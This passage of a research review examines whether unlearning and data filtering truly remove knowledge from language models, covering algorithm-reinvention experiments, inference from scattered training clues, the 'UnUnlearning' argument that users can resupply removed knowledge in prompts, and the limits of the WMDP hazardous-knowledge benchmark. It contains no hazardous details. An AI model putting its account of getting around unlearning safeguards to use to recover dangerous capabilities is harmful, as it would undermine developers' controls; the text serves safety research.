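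The exception among the easier algorithms was Moore's majority vote, which finds the item that makes up more than half of a list. It keeps one candidate and a counter, adding one when the next item matches the candidate and subtracting one when it doesn't. When the counter reaches zero, the next item becomes the candidate. The method fits in a few lines of code, yet none of the models found it in 128 attempts without a hint. With a step-by-step explanation, they succeeded in 44% to 100% of attempts.

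### Reinvention or memory?

A model that recovers an algorithm may have reinvented it or remembered it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning didn't guarantee removal, and they have no way to tell which happened in a successful attempt. They therefore treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on reinvention, because leftover memory can only raise it. This caution is needed for Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest routes, which the models had forgotten least. Gemma solved its problems more often after unlearning (88%) than before (52%).

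The upper limit holds only if unlearning left the models' reasoning intact, and there are reasons to doubt that it did. The judge withheld the reward from any answer that correctly described the algorithm's core idea, even one that presented it as a fresh derivation, so the training discouraged some of the reasoning the experiment was meant to test. It also did wider damage in some cases. After Gemma unlearned the Hungarian algorithm, which assigns tasks at the lowest total cost, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to 53%. Step-by-step explanations restored most of the average performance, but not for every algorithm. Gemma succeeded in only 6% of attempts at the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, a method for dividing a network, even with a full explanation, compared with 93% before unlearning.

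A second experiment shows that a model can fail completely with all its knowledge still in place. Without changing the weights, Zhao and colleagues stopped four models from writing the tokens that begin algorithms' names. Success rates fell by an average of 23 percentage points. For Stoer–Wagner, they fell from 70% and 93% to zero in the two smaller models. The ban reduced performance on general tests only slightly, far too little to explain these drops. Names seem to help models retrieve the methods they refer to.

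The study is therefore better evidence that these small models struggle to find difficult algorithms than that the algorithms were gone from the models. It also can't show what stronger systems could derive. As Zhao and colleagues note, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which combine language models with automated search, have discovered algorithms that outperform the best human designs on some tasks.

### Clues scattered through the training data

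Even an arbitrary fact can survive filtering if documents that never state it contain enough clues. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave five well-known cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from another city. One statement might put City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney. A single distance narrows the location to a circle on the globe, and a few distances together can identify the city. The reference cities were at least 2,000 km away so that the model couldn't copy the name of a close neighbour.

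The fine-tuned model named the right city 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. It could also answer questions about the city's country and typical food. An ordinary GPT-3.5 model given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt essentially failed, which suggests that the fine-tuned model had worked out the location during training.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. But the models' inferences were unreliable, and the training data consisted entirely of relevant clues, whereas real pretraining data mixes them with unrelated documents. The researchers thought the models of the time were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

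Later studies found other cases in which models learn things never stated in their training data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that was trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds and then behaved in general as if it lived in the nineteenth century. These inferences can also be wrong. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested five language models and found that the same mechanism produces both correct and false conclusions, because it links ideas that occur together whether or not one causes the other.

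None of these experiments involved hazardous facts. The best available evidence on those comes from O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which scored about as well as guessing on hazardous biology when the answer options were hidden. They were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of other text, so if that text contained clues to the answers, the models made little use of them, though larger models might do better.

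### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A user can also put the missing knowledge into the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argue in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that even perfect unlearning is therefore not enough to control what a model can do. They divide knowledge into "axioms", the basic facts, and "theorems", which a model can build from them. In their example, an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. A developer who removes the concept of a tiger has to keep "big" and "striped", because the model needs them for zebras. A user can then define a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again.

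The same is true of a model that was never exposed to tigers, so no unlearning method can prevent it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, though filters can't protect an open-weight model.

Their paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. In the algorithm study, a general hint raised the unlearned models' success rates by only 5 to 9 percentage points, while a step-by-step explanation raised them by 38 to 42. Users in that experiment would have needed to know most of the method already, although the models would still have saved them the work of turning it into a program.

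The argument is weaker for arbitrary details. A user who types in a missing temperature or date learns nothing when the model repeats it. The remaining danger is that the model might combine the detail with its general knowledge to solve a problem that the user couldn't.

### What WMDP measures

Most WMDP questions test specific knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *The WMDP Benchmark* that experts wrote questions about information that leads up to hazardous knowledge, lies close to it or forms one part of it. They point out that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. They also think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. This conclusion is less certain if the model could derive the missing knowledge or get it from a prompt.

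Some of WMDP's cyber security questions test skill rather than knowledge. One type shows a piece of code and asks which inputs would make it return a particular value, which a model has to work out. Deeb and Roger left such questions out of their reduced version of WMDP. Most of the questions they removed were false positives of an aggressive filter, so the much smaller size of their version doesn't mean that most of WMDP tests skill.

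Sondej and colleagues started from this reduced version and narrowed its biology questions to 189 with short answers, so they could test whether a model recalled each answer. These choices make it easier to measure whether particular facts are gone. But the test doesn't check whether the model can still reason its way to something dangerous, so a method can do very well on it without preventing that.
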